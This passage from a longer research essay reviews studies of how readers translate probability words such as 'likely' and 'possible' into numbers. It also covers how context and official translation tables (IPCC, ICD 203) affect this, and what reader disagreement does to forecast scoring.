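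The largest recent data set comes from an online quiz that Kucharski, in *CAPphrase*, released for public use in 2026. The 5,174 participants gave a number for each of 19 phrases, in an order randomized for each person. Thimons (2026) computed the summary figures in *Tidy Tuesday*, and the table shows them beside Wark's results and two other sources. *Perception of Probability Words* is a 2019 survey of 123 social media contacts, mostly undergraduates. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* (2024) is a systematic review that identified terms with consistent meanings across studies.

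| Source and measure | "Possible" | "Likely" | "Unlikely" | "Almost certain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wark, analysts: most common answer (share within 10 points) | 50 (53% of analysts) | 70 (83%) | 20 (80%) | 90 (99%) |
| *Perception of Probability Words*: median (middle half of answers) | – | 70 (65–75) | 20 (10–30) | 95 (90–98) |
| Thimons, from Kucharski's data: median (middle 80% of answers) | – | 75 (60–85) | 20 (5–30) | 95 (90–99) |
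| *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*: value (range) | 40 (30–60) | 70 (60–80) | 20 (10–30) | – |

Wark used the forms "possibly" and "almost certainly." The figures in brackets measure spread in different ways, so only the central values can be compared across rows. "Likely" is between 70 and 75 percent throughout, and "unlikely" is 20 percent in every row.

### Why averages agree when people do not

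These averages can be stable despite the wide disagreement reported in the same literature, as long as each survey samples a similar mix of people. Vogel and colleagues themselves cite Reagan's finding that people's figures for "likely" ran from 50 to 95 percent. If half of all readers took a word to mean 20 percent and the other half 80, every large survey would report a mean near 50 percent, even though no reader took the word to mean that.

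In the quiz data, the standard deviation for "likely," which is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the mean, was 10.3 points. The uncertainty in the mean is this figure divided by the square root of the number of people, 10.3 / √5,174, or about 0.14 points. For a survey of 70 people, the median size in the meta-analysis, the uncertainty would still be only about 1.2 points. The means of two such surveys would usually be close, although the people in each would disagree by ten points or more. It is therefore a mistake to read the narrow error bars around a pooled mean as a measure of agreement between readers.

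Even the averages are only roughly alike across studies. For 29 of the 35 expressions, Vogel and colleagues found that the study means differed by more than chance would explain. Some of this variation may come from the setting, because they combined studies that used bare word lists with studies set in medicine, banking and gambling. They also had to fill in missing standard deviations and sample sizes using values from the other studies.

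Averages vary more for some of the words doctors use to describe risk. In at least 24 English-language studies, researchers have asked lay people to put numbers on these words. The study averages ranged from 7 to 21 percent for "rare" and from 34 to 71 percent for "common." Individual answers ranged from 0 to 80 percent for "rare" and from 10 to 100 percent for "common." Pooled across studies, "rare" averaged about 10 percent and "very likely" 84 percent.

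The answers for "rare" and "common" overlap, but this can happen even when every patient gives "common" the higher number. If one person takes "rare" to mean 30 percent and "common" 80 percent, while another says 2 percent and 20 percent, the first person's "rare" is higher than the second person's "common." The range from the lowest to the highest answer also depends on a few unusual people and tends to grow with the size of the sample.

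Careless answers can inflate the standard deviation too. In Thimons's figures, "highly unlikely" has a larger standard deviation than "unlikely" (12.4 points against 11.3), even though the middle 80 percent of its answers cover a narrower range. Thimons included every response, whereas Kucharski removed answers more than four standard deviations from a phrase's mean, giving the example of people who misread "highly unlikely" as "highly likely."

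### Membership functions

A person who answers "70 percent" for "likely" may be almost as happy with 65 or 80. To capture this, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, replaced the single number with a membership function, which rates from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly) how well the word fits each probability.

Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, obtained the ratings without asking anyone for a number. Twenty graduate students saw a phrase on a screen above a spinner, a disc with a red sector and a yellow one. The yellow share of the disc was the probability that a pointer would stop on yellow. Each student moved an arrow along a line, far to the right if the phrase described that probability very well and far to the left if it did not describe it at all.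 In a second procedure, the students saw two spinners and moved the arrow toward the one that the phrase described better, moving it further the more confident they were. The two procedures gave functions of similar shape for the same person and phrase, though the first, direct procedure made the phrases look vaguer.

Suppose one reader's ratings for "likely" are as follows, with a rating of 0 everywhere else:

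| Probability | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well "likely" fits | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The ratings add up to 3. They don't have to add up to 1, because they measure fit and not how often the reader expects each probability. Budescu and Wallsten (1995), in *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, describe two ways to reduce such a function to one number. The first takes the peak, which is 70 percent here. The second takes an average of the probabilities, weighted by their ratings:

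(0.2 × 50 + 0.7 × 60 + 1 × 70 + 0.8 × 80 + 0.3 × 90) / 3 = 71

The function also explains why simple range questions are hard to interpret. For this reader, "likely" covers 50 to 90 percent if any rating above zero counts, but only 60 to 80 percent if the rating must be at least 0.5. Two people who understand a word the same way could give different ranges because one of them requires a higher rating.

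When Wallsten and colleagues asked people directly for a lower and an upper limit, the median range was about 10 points wide for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible." Budescu and Wallsten also report that people's functions differ in shape. For "unlikely," 67 percent of the functions in one experiment rose to a peak and then fell, while 25 percent only fell as the probability increased. People whose functions peaked thought "unlikely" fit some very small probabilities less well than moderately small ones, while those whose functions only fell thought the word fit better the smaller the probability was.

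### Consistency within one person

Rapoport and colleagues found that a person's membership functions were stable from one session to another but differed substantially between people. Budescu and Wallsten cite three groups in which answers varied far more between people than across one person's repeated answers: US Army personnel, psychologists, and children aged 9 to 15.

Vogel and colleagues cite Dhami and Wallsten (2005) for the view that each person has a stable vocabulary of probability phrases, which may differ considerably from other people's. In the experiment behind this view, 29 students each chose seven phrases and ranked them from lowest to highest. They chose 102 different phrases in all, 64 of which appeared on only one student's list. The students then used their phrases to describe 100 spinners. For 28 of the 29, the typical spinner probabilities for the phrases followed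 the student's own ranking exactly. Different phrases with the same rank on two students' lists tended to have similar meanings. The same phrase could rank differently on different lists, with "good chance" ranging from fourth to sixth.

Consistency also depends on the task. In a 1988 experiment that Budescu and Wallsten describe, 20 people chose phrases for the probabilities shown on 11 spinners, six times each. In about half the cases, the use of a phrase varied more within one person than between people. This is compatible with the other results, because someone asked for the best number for "likely" can say 70 percent every time and still use the word for a spinner at 60 percent on one occasion and 80 percent on another. A scorer who knows the number a writer gives for a word therefore still knows only roughly what the writer meant by it in a particular sentence.

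### The split meaning of "possible"

Kent had reserved "possible" for matters whose odds nobody could estimate, and the surveys suggest why the word is hard to translate into a number. It can mean only that something is not ruled out, which fits no particular number, but saying that something is possible can also suggest a real but modest chance. Someone who takes the word in the first sense but must give a single number may choose 50 percent because it lies in the middle.

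When a respondent marked several adjacent figures, Wark recorded their mean. He noted that this would have turned Kent's own range of 10 to 90 percent into 50. A respondent who thought "possibly" could mean almost anything would therefore have counted as agreeing with one who thought it meant exactly an even chance. The 53 percent agreement on the word may thus overstate how many analysts shared a meaning.

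People give different numbers for the same expression partly because each person's own understanding of it is vague. If a reader accepts a range more than 50 points wide, the single number they report is partly arbitrary. Rapoport and colleagues could not detect the full width of the range for "possible" because they showed the word only with probabilities from 32 to 77 percent.

Related phrases are similarly ambiguous. In Thimons's figures, "could happen," "may happen" and "might happen" all have a median of 40 percent, and the middle 80 percent of answers for "might happen" run from 15 to 60. "Realistic possibility" has a higher median, 60 percent, and the widest spread of the 19 phrases, from 25 to 80 for the middle 80 percent of answers. *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026), an analysis of the same data that the AI model Claude wrote without human steering, found that most people put the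 phrase near 60 percent but a sizeable minority put it below 30. The minority may hear it as a caveat, as in "only a realistic possibility."

The clinical review nevertheless lists "possible" among its five reliable terms, at 40 percent. Its criterion was consistency across studies, but studies can find similar averages even when many readers' own estimates differ from the average. The review's range for "possible", 30 to 60 percent, is also the widest of the five. The listing is therefore weak support for using the word with an individual patient.

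### How much disagreement people expect

Confusion would do less harm if writers expected it, because they could add a number or an explanation. Brun and Teigen tested whether doctors expect it in 1988 by asking them to give, for each of 14 phrases, a range that would contain 90 percent of other doctors' interpretations. On average, the ranges contained less than 65 percent of those interpretations. Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson found in 1994 that auditors' ranges for 23 phrases contained 56 percent on average.

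The doctors in Brun and Teigen's research overestimated how much they agreed on the meaning of probability words, much as a forecaster can be overconfident about events. Budescu and Wallsten report that these doctors agreed with one another more than parents of young children did, so the agreement they overestimated was already fairly high. A doctor who assumes that a patient understands the words as colleagues do could be further off.

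### The case that the problem is overstated

Some evidence suggests that words communicate better than the widest ranges imply. People largely agree on the order of the common expressions. In *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, Kong, Barnett and Mosteller found that physicians, medical students and other professionals gave almost the same median values for 12 expressions. An earlier study included seven of those expressions, and their means fell in the same order, though the numbers differed. Vogel and colleagues describe a similar result for 23 expressions in British, Greek and Malaysian samples.

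The quiz also asked participants which of two phrases conveyed a higher probability. *How likely is 'likely'?* reports a correlation of 0.995 between the ranking from these choices and the ranking by median number. When a participant's own numbers for two phrases were more than 40 points apart, the participant's choice agreed with them 99 percent of the time. When the numbers were within five points of each other, the choice agreed 73 percent of the time. Much of the remaining disagreement concerns near-synonyms, such as "likely" and "probable," where the order hardly matters.

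A shared ranking of the terms is enough to check whether a writer's stronger claims come true more often. But Budescu and Wallsten cite an experiment of their own in which individuals ranked some terms in opposite orders.

People also agree well about words for the ends and the middle of the scale. In the quiz, answers for "about even" had a standard deviation of 3.7 points, and those for "almost certain" had one of 5.8. But a few points near certainty can matter a great deal, for example to someone deciding whether to board an aircraft. The middle 80 percent of answers for "almost certain" ran from 90 to 99 percent, so the implied chance of being wrong ran from 10 percent to 1 percent, a tenfold difference.

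Between these points, a writer could keep to words that readers interpret fairly consistently. The clinical review recommends "very likely" for 90 percent and "very unlikely" for 10 percent, in addition to "possible," "likely" and "unlikely." It still advises doctors to give the numerical range with the word.

The earlier result about averaging readers' errors gives a way to judge how serious the disagreement is. If readings do not depend on the outcome, disagreement adds the variance of the readings to the expected Brier score. With the quiz's standard deviations, that comes to

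- 0.001 for "about even";
- 0.011 for "likely";
- 0.042 for "realistic possibility."

The average penalty for "likely" is about 0.011, a third of the 0.033 in the earlier example with four readers. By this measure, ambiguity is a modest problem for common words and a serious one for a few phrases.

The measure is less useful for predicting whether a reader will judge the writer fairly. The middle 80 percent of quiz answers for "likely" ran from 60 to 85 percent. If 65 of a writer's 100 "likely" claims were true, a reader who took the word to mean 60 percent would think the writer underconfident, while one who took it to mean 85 percent would think the writer overconfident.

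### What a list of words leaves out

Budescu and Wallsten point out that people who see a word on a bare list may supply their own context. One reader may imagine rain and another a plane crash, but they might agree if both read the word in the same forecast. The surveys could therefore overstate disagreement. A bare list can also understate it. In Beyth-Marom's 1982 study, political forecasters put numbers on 14 terms and disagreed more about most of them when the terms appeared in paragraphs from their own organization's reports. Their readings of "likely" ranged from 30 to 80 percent, according to *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*.

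Numerical answers add some false precision. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, found that more than half of the quiz answers were multiples of 10 and almost a third ended in 5. When one person says 70 percent and another says 75, the gap may reflect only how they round. Respondents must also give a number when they may have none in mind, the difficulty Lyon raised about degrees of belief.

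Participants in these surveys are rarely a fair sample of the people who read forecasts. Most of Kucharski's were native English speakers, many lived in Britain or the United States, and all had chosen to take a quiz about probability words. He found only small differences by country and age within this group (American estimates were about 1.03 times the British ones), but people outside it might answer differently.

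The most important limitation of these surveys is that they record how people interpret a word outside real communication, so they do not show what a particular writer meant by it. Budescu and Wallsten describe a 1990 experiment that came closer to this question. Forecasters described the chances of events in both words and numbers, and other people bid on lotteries that depended on those events. The researchers also measured the bidders' membership functions for the forecasters' phrases. In about half the cases, the bidder's understanding of the chosen phrase fit the intended probability better than their understanding of any other phrase that forecaster used. Budescu and Wallsten call this remarkable given the range of vocabulary.

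## Experiments on context, wording and translation tables

Most of the surveys showed people a probability word without any context. When experimenters put the word into a forecast, the number people assign to it changes with the event being forecast and with how the phrase is worded. These changes are a problem for a scorer who uses one fixed number per word, even if that number is right on average.

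### How the event changes the word

Readers assign higher probabilities to many probability words when the event is common. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, asked professional weather forecasters to put numbers on such words in medical cases. They also asked students to interpret matched forecasts that differed only in how probable the event was beforehand. Words such as "possible" and "usually" received much higher numbers when the base rate was high. Weather forecasters learn to attach particular numbers to particular phrases, but Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, note that their answers vary just as much as other people's when the context changes.

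Base rates also affect which words people choose. Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, describe an experiment in which people learned the numerical chance of catching malaria on a trip. They described it in stronger words if the trip was to Calcutta than if it was to Honolulu, where they chose phrases such as "quite unlikely." Someone who chooses words this way will call a common event "likely" at a lower probability than a rare one. Readers, however, take "likely" to mean a higher probability when the event is common.

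Suppose a well-calibrated writer means 60 percent by "likely" for common events and 80 percent for rare ones, while readers understand 80 and 60. A scorer who fixes the word at 70 percent will find the writer overconfident by 10 points about common events and underconfident by 10 about rare ones. If the scorer instead uses the numbers readers give in each context, both errors double to 20 points. These figures are invented, and the people in the malaria experiment were describing a number they had been given, which is not quite the same as writing a forecast. But a scorer can't count on readers to correct for context.

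Context influences how people interpret a forecast even when the forecast is a number. Windschitl and Weber, in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, gave people experts' numerical forecasts and asked them to rate how certain the events felt on scales without numbers. The ratings changed with the context, partly because of how typical the event seemed of its setting, regardless of what people believed about its base rate.

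The severity of an event also affects how people interpret probability phrases. Weber and Hilton, in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), asked people what probability their doctor had in mind when using a phrase such as "slight chance" about warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer. The answers depended on how serious the condition seemed as well as how common it was, and context also had strong effects that neither factor explained. Serious conditions are often rare, so the two influences are hard to separate. Harris and Corner, in *Communicating Environmental Risks* (2011), varied severity independently of the base rate and still found a systematic effect in three studies.

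Severity matters partly because speakers try to be tactful. According to Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, doctors may say that a tumor is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and save "probably" for cases where they are quite certain. Patients often recognize the understatement, but it misleads those who take the words literally. It can also mislead a scorer. Suppose a doctor calls 100 tumors "possibly" malignant, means 70 percent each time, and is right about 70 of them. If the scorer sets "possibly" at 40 percent, the doctor looks underconfident by 30 points. If the same doctor used "possibly" to mean 40 percent when talking about harmless rashes, and was right 40 percent of the time, the doctor would look well calibrated.

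### Phrases that point toward or away from an event

Two phrases can express the same probability and still lead readers to different conclusions. "There is a small chance that she will win" draws attention to her winning, while "it is doubtful that she will win" draws attention to her losing. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun call this property of a phrase its directionality.

Researchers test whether a phrase points toward an event or away from it by asking people to complete a sentence with a reason. People told that a tennis player has "a chance" of winning mention her strength and skill, while people told that her victory is "uncertain" mention her opponent's. Adding "very" also reveals the direction, because it raises the probability of a positive phrase and lowers that of a negative one, so "very likely" is more than "likely" and "very unlikely" is less than "unlikely." A few phrases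 are mixed, such as "a small probability," in which the noun points toward the event and the adjective points away from it.

In Teigen and Brun's best-known experiment, a patient was considering a new and controversial treatment for migraine. Some participants read that there was "some possibility" it would help, and nearly all would have advised her to try it. Others read that it was "quite uncertain" it would help, and only a third would have done so. People took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30 to 35 percent. Of those given only a numerical probability, 58 percent recommended the treatment.

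A scorer who sets both phrases at 33 percent gives them identical scores, about 0.45 if the treatment works and 0.11 if it fails. This is right if the score is meant to measure only probability judgment, but readers will probably judge the two phrases differently. Teigen cites an experiment on flood forecasts in which directionality was a better predictor than the size of the stated probability of how correct people thought a forecast had been. If the treatment works, readers may therefore give credit to a writer who said "some possibility" but not to one who said "quite uncertain", although both meant the same number.

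The direction of a phrase also indicates whether an estimate has risen or fallen. People tend to call an event "probable" if its probability has risen from 30 to 60 percent, and "not certain" if it has fallen from 90 to 60. Looking up "not certain" is little help to a scorer, since people in one study gave it numbers from 5 to 70 percent. Direction affects how people combine matching opinions from two advisers as well. If both advisers call a rise in share prices "rather likely," people infer that it is "quite likely," but if both call it "not completely certain," people infer a lower chance than either adviser stated.

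Negative phrases produce more disagreement than positive ones. When Wintle and colleagues asked people to interpret intelligence forecasts, the standard deviation of their best estimates was 20.7 points for "unlikely" and 13.0 for "likely." By the earlier formula, this disagreement among readers adds about 0.043 to the expected Brier score for "unlikely" and 0.017 for "likely." In Kucharski's quiz, which gave the words without context, the two standard deviations differed by only a point.

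Some readers may take "unlikely" to mean that something will not happen. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research in which people most often applied the word to outcomes that had never occurred, such as an exam grade that no student had received. If a perfectly calibrated writer uses "unlikely" for events with a 20 percent chance, such readers may judge the writer wrong about one time in five.

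### The climate panel's table

Official translation tables are meant to override these habits. One of the most thoroughly tested is used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In its reports, "very likely" means above 90 percent, "likely" above 66, "unlikely" below 33 and "very unlikely" below 10.

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por gave 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the report's authors intended, and the lowest and highest values they thought consistent with it. A control group saw only the words. A translation group read the panel's table and could reopen it by clicking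 a button. Two other groups saw a range printed beside each word, either the panel's full range or a narrower one inside it.

Having the table nearby helped only a little. For the four main terms, the control group gave ranges wholly inside the official range 6 percent of the time, compared with 13.5 percent for the translation group. Printing the numbers in the sentence helped more, cutting the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53 to 41 percent.

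| Term | Official range | Median without printed numbers | Median with printed numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without printed numbers, the typical reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely," perhaps partly because of how the sentences were worded. Budescu and colleagues rewrote four of the panel's statements to get enough examples of the negative terms, and three of these became double negatives, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent." A reader who missed one negative would have answered at the wrong end of the scale. The comparison was also not fully randomized, because the first 79 volunteers could be assigned only to the two groups without printed numbers.

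Although the positive terms did not have this problem, a quarter of the volunteers still read "very likely" as less than 70 percent. But a simple count of answers outside the range exaggerates the failure, because the typical answer for "very likely," 86 percent, missed the range by only about four points.

The volunteers also gave "likely" higher numbers in a sentence about the most extreme hot nights, cold nights and cold days than in one about a 4-meter rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues suggest that the first event was vaguer, and that the volunteers' doubt about what would count as extreme affected how they read "likely". The two events also differ in other ways, including severity.

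A much larger study followed in 2014. Budescu (2016) recounts in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that he and his co-workers collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight IPCC sentences, either with access to the panel's table or with the numerical range printed beside each probability term. In every sample, people interpreted the probabilities as closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. Their best estimates fell within the official range 27 percent of the time with the table and 40 percent with printed ranges. The printed ranges also made the terms easier to tell apart and their interpretations more similar across languages.

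Wintle and colleagues report that participants in the multi-country study opened the table only about one time in eight. In the group's earlier survey of Americans, the match was 21 percent without guidance and 19 percent with the table, so offering it made no useful difference.

More surprisingly, 60 percent of answers missed a range printed in the same sentence. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma, who reported the study for SciDev.Net, that people may have let their own judgment of the event's probability influence their answers. Someone who doubts that heat waves will become more frequent may answer 60 percent even when the sentence specifies more than 90. The panel's one-sided ranges may also confuse people. "Likely" officially covers 66 to 100 percent, including the values that also count as "very likely," but a reader could reasonably assume that it stops at 90. Wintle and colleagues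 cite an experiment in which readers came closer to the panel's meaning when the text gave both ends of the range.

### Four ways of showing the US ranges

The ICD 203 ranges have two explicit ends and scarcely overlap, so they give translation tables a better chance. Wintle and colleagues tested them on 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia. Each person read eight statements from US intelligence reports, two for each of the terms "very unlikely," "unlikely," "likely" and "very likely," and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of what the report's authors meant. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four formats:

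- the word alone, as a control;
- the word with a link to the full table;
- the word with a tooltip, a small box that shows the range when the cursor rests on the word;
- the word followed by its range in brackets.

They measured agreement by dividing the overlap between a person's range and the official one by the total span of the two ranges. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15 percent and the official range is 5–20 percent, the overlap is 10 points and the total span is 19, so the agreement is 53 percent.

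Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this measure lowers the scores of readers whose ranges are narrower than the official one. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–75 percent has understood ICD 203 correctly, since the whole range lies within the official 55–80 percent, but scores only 60 percent. They re-analyzed the data using the share of the reader's range that lay within the official one, which gives that reader 100 percent. They also discarded answers in which the lowest estimate exceeded the highest, whereas Wintle and colleagues had reordered the numbers.

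| Format | Overlap, Wintle and colleagues | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin | Best estimates in range, Wintle and colleagues | Best estimates in range, Mandel and Irwin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 32% | 51% | 59% | 60% |
| Link to table | 39% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Tooltip | 40% | 60% | 65% | 68% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% | 83% |

Agreement rose in every format under the more lenient measure, but it was still far higher with brackets than in any other format. Mandel and Irwin therefore kept the original conclusion that the intelligence agencies' current method does little to coordinate meaning. The best estimates also support this conclusion, and they don't depend on how overlap is measured. The link to the table raised the share of best estimates in range by 5 to 7 percentage points, while the brackets raised it by about 23.

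The table performed poorly partly because people seldom used it. Only 47 percent of those who could open it ever did, typically for two of the eight statements. Among them, the original overlap measure rose to 44 percent, still well below the figure for brackets. Even this comparison may overstate the table's benefit, because people who open it may be more careful readers in general.

The official ranges in brackets seem to have helped participants interpret each sentence without teaching them the scale. After the eight statements, participants said what the four terms meant to them personally, outside any report. Those who had seen the ranges gave much the same best estimates as those who had not. Readers who learn the ranges in one report may therefore go back to their own meanings in the next.

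"Unlikely" had the worst agreement in both analyses, with only 55 percent of best estimates in range when Mandel and Irwin combined the formats. The reason may be that the typical reading of "unlikely" in surveys of bare words was 20 percent, the bottom of its official range of 20–45, so a reader with a slightly lower figure in mind falls outside. The typical reading of "likely" in the surveys was 70 to 75 percent, well inside its range.

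The average interpretation of a word can also differ widely between studies. Wintle's participants gave "likely" a mean of 73 percent in the intelligence statements. In the earlier American survey on climate, the mean was 54 percent, even though the IPCC's definition of the word is more extreme than the intelligence definition. The topic, the people and the presentation all differed, so nobody can attribute the 19-point gap to one cause. A scorer who used either study's mean for "likely" would have badly misjudged how readers in the other study understood the word.

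Putting a numerical range in brackets after a probability term creates a new ambiguity. Mandel and Irwin point out that if an analyst writes that an attack is "likely (55–80%)," readers may take the range as the analyst's own estimate for that attack, when it only defines the word. The analyst's actual estimate might be 75–85 percent, which overlaps the ranges of two official terms. They suggest dropping the word and giving only the analyst's range.

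Budescu prefers to keep both the word and the numerical range, and would let writers narrow the range when the evidence allows, for instance to "likely (65–75%)." In the 2009 experiment, people who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ones themselves, with a median width of 19 points for "likely" instead of 32. But a reader who sees the default range would still not know whether the writer chose it or just left it in place.

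The order of the word and the number also matters. The European Food Safety Authority's guidance reports that "unlikely (20% chance)" led people toward extreme outcomes, as "unlikely" alone did, while "20% chance (unlikely)" did not. Readers seem to give most weight to whichever comes first.

### Tables built from readers' own usage

If people ignore a translation table that conflicts with how they already use the words, an organization could base the table on that usage. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, tried two ways to do this. One plots how many people choose each number as their best estimate for a word, and puts the boundary between neighboring words where their curves cross. The other averages people's ratings of how well each word fits each probability (their membership functions), and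 assigns each probability to the word with the highest average rating.

They built the climate tables from the answers of more than 300 Americans and tested them on British and Australian readers of IPCC sentences.

| Term | IPCC | From best estimates | From membership functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
| Likely | above 66% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
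| Very unlikely | below 10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |

Between 41 and 50 percent of the British and Australian readers' estimates fell within the new tables' ranges, compared with 25 to 27 percent for the IPCC's, even though these readers had access to the IPCC's table and had never seen the new ones. Little of this gain comes from the new ranges being wider, since random answers would fall in the right range 25 percent of the time with the new tables and about 22 percent with the IPCC's.

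However, the new tables would be awkward for writers. In the one built from membership functions, an event with a 40 percent chance is "likely," because the method divides the whole scale among only four words. None of the four means an even chance, so "likely" and "unlikely" cover the middle of the scale between them. The boundaries therefore depend on which words are on the list as well as on what people mean by them.

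The method did better with intelligence analysts and a fuller list of words. Ho and colleagues built tables from the ratings of 34 Canadian analysts and tested them on 27 British ones. The table based on membership functions matched 79 percent of the British analysts' judgments. The table from the simpler method, based on best estimates, matched 58 percent, the one used by Britain's Defence Intelligence 56 percent, and the US table 53 percent. For most phrases, the British analysts' judgments were closer to the US table than to the British one.

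These are small samples of people in the same profession, and even the best table misses a fifth of their judgments. It would probably miss more among policymakers. Ho and colleagues say that no table will suit every use. "Unlikely" may need a different range for the side effects of a painkiller than for those of an experimental treatment for a deadly disease.

### Words compared with lines

Because intelligence agencies resist using numbers, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, tested whether pictures communicate probability better than words. They showed 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets charts in which lines linked 12 people to an insurgent group. Each line showed the probability that the person belonged to the group, using either a phrase, the line's darkness or its thickness. The participants then estimated each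 probability.

| Measure | Words | Darkness | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who took the scale to run the expected way | 98% | 81% | 93% |
| Sensitivity (1 is perfect) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Average gap between highest and lowest estimate | 64 points | 56 points | 53 points |
| Same answer when an item appeared again | 84% | 63% | 54% |

Sensitivity is the slope of a line fitted to each person's estimates, and it equals 1 if the estimate rises 10 points when the intended probability rises 10 points. Words did significantly better than thickness on sensitivity and on repeated items, but not significantly better than darkness on either. The differences in the gap between people were not significant. Nobody had told the participants whether darker or thicker meant more probable, so a chart with a key might do better. But a key for shades of gray is another translation table, and a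 scorer would need it to convert a gray line into a number.

The phrases themselves conveyed the intended probabilities poorly. Most came from the scale that Britain's intelligence assessment profession now uses. On that scale, "remote chance" means about 2.5 percent, but the participants' median answer was 30 percent, compared with 10 percent for "highly unlikely." Their median for "realistic possibility" was 60 percent rather than the intended 45 percent. English was a second language for these participants, as it is for many people who read NATO reports, but "realistic possibility" also had a median of 60 percent in Kucharski's quiz, where most respondents were native speakers.

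### "Likely" in different official tables

A reader who does consult a table may consult the wrong one, because allied organizations define the same word differently.

| Table | Range for "likely" | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| UK Defence Intelligence, earlier table | 55–70% | 62.5% |
| UK, current scale | 55–75% | 65% |
| US, ICD 203 | 55–80% | 67.5% |
| NATO | 60–90% | 75% |
| European Food Safety Authority | 66–90% | 78% |
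| IPCC | 66–100% | 83% |

An American analyst who puts the chance of an attack at 85 percent must write "very likely," while a NATO analyst with the same belief writes "likely." At 57 percent, the American writes "likely" and the NATO analyst writes "even chance." The earlier British table had no term for 72 percent, which fell between the ranges for "likely" and "very likely."

The choice of table can also determine whether a writer looks well calibrated. In the earlier example, 65 of the writer's 100 "likely" claims came true. That share is within the American, British and NATO ranges for "likely", but just below the food authority's and the IPCC's. If 85 had come true, the writer would look underconfident by the American and British tables, but the share would be within the other three ranges.

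### The case for fewer categories

The former analyst who argued in The Cipher Brief for four bands instead of seven blamed analysts' neglect of ICD 203 on the scale itself. In the analyst's view, analysts write "likely" and "unlikely" because those words work better for them than specific percentages, and much of their most useful work happens in emails and phone calls, where nobody stops to consult a seven-point scale. The analyst had also sat through debates over "likely" versus "very likely" and concluded in hindsight that the choice would have made no difference to the customer.

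The Canadian analysts that Ho and colleagues studied gave almost the same ratings to "very likely" and "almost certainly," and to "remote chance" and "very unlikely," so in practice they barely made some of the official distinctions. When the researchers dropped the most extreme terms, the US table matched British analysts' judgments about as well as the tables built from usage did.

Using fewer bands would also reduce average accuracy only slightly. Suppose a writer's true probabilities are spread evenly between 1 and 99 percent and the scorer replaces each with the midpoint of its band. The seven ICD 203 bands then add about 0.0033 to the expected Brier score, and four equal bands would add 0.0050. The difference of 0.0017 is far smaller than the 0.011 penalty from readers' disagreement about "likely" in the quiz. But the average does not reflect how much precision matters in some cases.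 For example, four equal bands would give the same word to a 2 percent and a 20 percent chance of war.

The proposal's vocabulary is weaker, because one of its four terms is "possible," for 30–50 percent, and few words have a less settled meaning. The analyst also writes of customers needing to know that something was "likely, and more than probable," although ICD 203 treats the two words as synonyms. If someone who edited thousands of assessments distinguishes them, ICD 203's table has not fixed their meaning even among the people it was written for.

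### What a table lets a scorer assume

Scorers can hold writers to a translation table they have agreed to use. If an analyst has agreed to write under ICD 203, a scorer may treat every "likely" as 55–80 percent, however readers interpreted it. An analyst who privately meant 90 percent has broken the rule and has no grounds to object to the score.

Using the table to score forecasts is fair, but it shows what the writer meant only if the writer followed the table, and analysts' habits give reason for doubt. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, describes a study in which 119 CIA analysts listed the probability phrases they used. The lists contained 170 different phrases, and even "likely" and "unlikely" appeared on only about 70 of them. Dhami's own research with 26 British analysts also found that their wording varied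 widely and left out some of the official phrases. Both studies asked analysts for their natural vocabulary, so analysts may follow the table more closely in finished reports, where editors can enforce it.

No directive binds readers to the table. About two-thirds of their best estimates fell in the official range when they could click to see the table, and about six in ten did when they had no table. If writers followed the table only as reliably as the readers who could click to see it, and independently of them, a writer and a reader would both be in range only about 44 percent of the time. Printing the range in the sentence raises the share of readers' estimates in range to about 83 percent. That is high enough for a scorer to treat the range as roughly shared, at least for ranges like those in ICD 203. The IPCC results show that printing the range can fail badly when the ranges are different.

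A writer can mean 57 percent by "likely" and a reader can understand 78 percent even though both follow the table. If people's meanings were spread evenly over the 55–80 percent range, their standard deviation would be 7.2 points, compared with 10.3 in the quiz, where people had no table. Following the table perfectly would therefore cut the penalty from disagreement by about half, from 0.011 to 0.005. The writer would have to give a narrower range or a single number to remove the rest.

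## Scoring published forecasts that use words

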